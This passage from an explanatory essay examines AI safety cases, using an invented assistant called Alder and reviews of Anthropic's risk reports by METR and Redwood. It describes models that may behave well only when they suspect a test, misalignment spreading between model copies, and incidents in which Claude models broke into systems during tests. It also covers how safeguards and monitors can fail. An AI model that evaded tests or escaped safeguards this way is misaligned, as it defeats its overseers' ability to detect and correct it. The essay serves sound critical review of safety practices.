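Some harms grow much faster. Suppose the attack on Alder doubles the number of affected companies every four hours. It reaches 8 companies after 12 hours, 64 after a day and about 1,000 after 40 hours. A provider that stops nine such attacks in 12 hours each and the tenth in three days averages 18 hours. But the tenth attack would have reached all 5,000 customers. The slowest plausible response therefore matters more here than the mean time to detection.

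This support is no help if the first failure is itself a catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without anyone noticing, but less against harms from one-off actions.

### Access is limited or grows in stages

Limiting access reduces both the number of people who can exploit a flaw and the damage from the first failure. In a staged release, the provider starts with a few customers and admits more only if no serious problem appears.

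Suppose Alder 5 goes to 10 companies, then 100, then 1,000, for four weeks each, before everyone gets it. If a flaw causes a visible failure once in 10,000 company-weeks, it has only a 36% chance of appearing before the full release. If it appears in the last stage, it can affect at most 1,000 companies. The stages are better at limiting the damage from a rare flaw than at finding it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest version, but researchers didn't discover the odd vocabulary entries until 2023.

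Small stages can also be misleading if the harm depends on scale. Suppose each infected copy of Alder writes to 50 outside companies, and every one of them that uses Alder becomes infected. If 1% of companies use Alder, each infection causes half a new one on average, and an outbreak dies out after about two companies. If 4% use it, each infection causes two more on average, and the outbreak keeps growing. The threshold is 2%, where each infection causes one more, so a clean record at 1% is very little evidence of what would happen at 4%.

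The provider needs evidence that the limits hold and that the early customers resemble the later ones. If the weights were stolen or published, the limits would no longer support the argument. Keeping a model unreleased does not necessarily limit its use either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release its strongest model in August. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used that model heavily to write software and generate training data. Withholding a model protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against what the model might do inside the company.

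### Society could absorb the failure

Even if everything else fails, the harm may not be catastrophic, because people can recover from it. Alder's provider would need evidence that its customers keep backups Alder can't reach, have practised restoring them and can work without the assistant in the meantime.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Most of the affected computers were running again within about a week. Society recovered from this failure, at great expense, because the damage was reversible and enough people knew how to repair it.

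An AI failure could be harder to absorb if a model had replaced the people who used to do the work, or if the backup service depended on the same model. Recovery also doesn't help people who have died. A provider has very little control over how well its customers can recover. It can ask a hospital to keep a backup, but it can't make the hospital practise using it. The ability to recover is more convincing as a reason to expect a smaller disaster than as the main reason to expect none.

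### Revising the claim as evidence arrives

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before a product goes into use and seldom revise it. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a system that links each part of a safety case to measurements, as developers of self-driving cars already do. When a measurement crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it so that people can revise them. The paper demonstrates the system on a safety case template for hacking abilities.

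For Alder, the links might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Part of the argument | Signal | Limit | If the signal crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards rarely fail together | Planted attacks that get past both | 0.15% | Withdraw the claim and block outside messages from Alder |
| The provider stops an outbreak in time | Slowest of the last ten drills | 12 hours | Reduce the maximum number of customers |
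| Outbreaks die out | Share of customers' contacts that use Alder | 1.5% | Admit no new customers |
| Alder 4.1 is the only version in use | Requests that reach other versions | None | Write a separate case for the other version |

These triggers change what the provider is entitled to claim, whereas triggers in a monitoring plan start an investigation or a repair. Suppose users get tired of the approval question and start approving 20% of malicious messages instead of 1%. Alder and its filter work as before, and no attack has happened. But even if the safeguards fail independently, 0.2% of attacks would now get past both, so the claim no longer holds.

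A dynamic case can respond only to doubts that somebody has linked to a signal, and people may disagree about whether a signal has crossed its limit. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI began to help. Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

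### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the most detailed public attempts at a safety case for a frontier model. The August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and includes Anthropic's models up to 15 July, among them Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. The section most relevant to undiscovered flaws covers misalignment, a tendency to act against what a model's developers or users intend, in settings where it could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in February.

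The argument has eight claims:

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Harm from known misalignment | Low expected harm |
| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4. Harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low expected harm |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that depends on context | Likely |
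| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The analysis covers the important routes to harm | Sufficiently |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

Claims 3 to 6 concern flaws that Anthropic has not found, although claim 5 also covers known ones. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", a sentence that Redwood Research quotes and challenges. Anthropic is more careful in the August version, where it accepts that such propensities may exist and considers how likely they are, how much harm they could do and what would stop them.

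Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on four pieces of evidence taken together. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the models' behaviour, both suggest that such a flaw is unlikely. Experiments with deliberately adverse training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

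How much several lines of evidence together reduce the chance of missing a flaw depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four lines has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If they are independent, all four miss it 0.16% of the time. If a shared blind spot defeats all of them in 5% of cases, the figure is about 5%. An obvious possible source of a shared blind spot is a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. It could pass the current assessment, and an earlier model like it could have created a reassuring record. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes, may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and may change suddenly in their abilities or tendencies with scale. It also acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

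Three METR researchers assessed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

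One reason was that Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The other was that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had raised a related doubt in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might have detected that it was being tested.

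Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion, but METR bases it mostly on the first of the five supports, which will stop holding as models improve. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic can't apply the conclusion to it without better evidence about Anthropic's safeguards or the model's behaviour. Anthropic had already released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before METR published its review.

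Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in February's report, also called *Risk Report* (2026). One section was about whether Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but based its view partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

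A risk report can leave out a route to harm, which would defeat the seventh claim. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of misalignment that spreads among copies of a model during use, for instance through shared memory. A model could then pass every test before release and become misaligned afterwards. According to Redwood, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was the only company risk report that had explicitly discussed this for a particular release.

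### Does a safety case invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of safety. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The standard example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during mid-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire had been in the aircraft for decades, and a safety case that engineers had finished about a year earlier should have caught them. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.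 They had treated the safety case as paperwork, and its main author had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

An AI provider can make the same mistake when it has a long record of uneventful use, or when an incident has a convenient explanation. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from that letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes this episode, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration was real, but a sceptical analyst would also have asked why the models didn't stop.

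The best reply to Leveson is that a provider that doesn't write its argument down has the same bias, and nobody can see where its argument is weak. An explicit argument is easier to stress-test, which Buhl and colleagues consider one of the main benefits of a safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", to remind people that they were looking for risks. Because Anthropic had separated the parts of its argument, METR could identify which ones the conclusion depended on.

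This reply is convincing only if someone with enough information and freedom tries to refute the case. Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. While collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed. Anthropic's document also includes a review by Claude, which may catch reasoning errors but can't offer much independent assurance about whether Claude is misaligned.

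Readers may still be unable to check the result. METR had much greater access for a separate study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence behind them.

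*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that reviewing companies' safety cases is premature because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks outside investigators should instead form their own hypotheses about the risk, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. A provider can combine the two approaches, since a good investigation would supply the evidence that its safety case lacks. For now, though, Cotra's approach seems more likely to find a flaw that the provider has not thought of.

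### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can learn a lot from how a provider answers specific questions. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked what period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs had covered. The Office also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents, and there was a fourth.

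| Question | An answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| What harm does the claim rule out, how much of it and for how long? | "The model is safe" |
| Which versions and uses does it cover, including those inside the company? | Only the version on sale |
| What would an undiscovered flaw have to do to cause the harm? | A list of known flaws and their repairs |
| Of the attacks that beat one safeguard, how many beat the next? | Separate failure rates, multiplied together |
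| When did somebody last confirm that every safeguard was on? | "Our policy requires it" |
| How fast could the harm grow, and how slow was the worst drill? | An average response time |
| What did the search leave out? | The number of transcripts it included |
| Would the same tests have exposed a model known to be dangerous? | "Our model passed them all" |
| Who tried to prove the claim false, what could they not see, and who could stop them from publishing? | The names of the people who approved it |
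| What finding would make you withdraw the claim? | "We monitor the situation continuously" |
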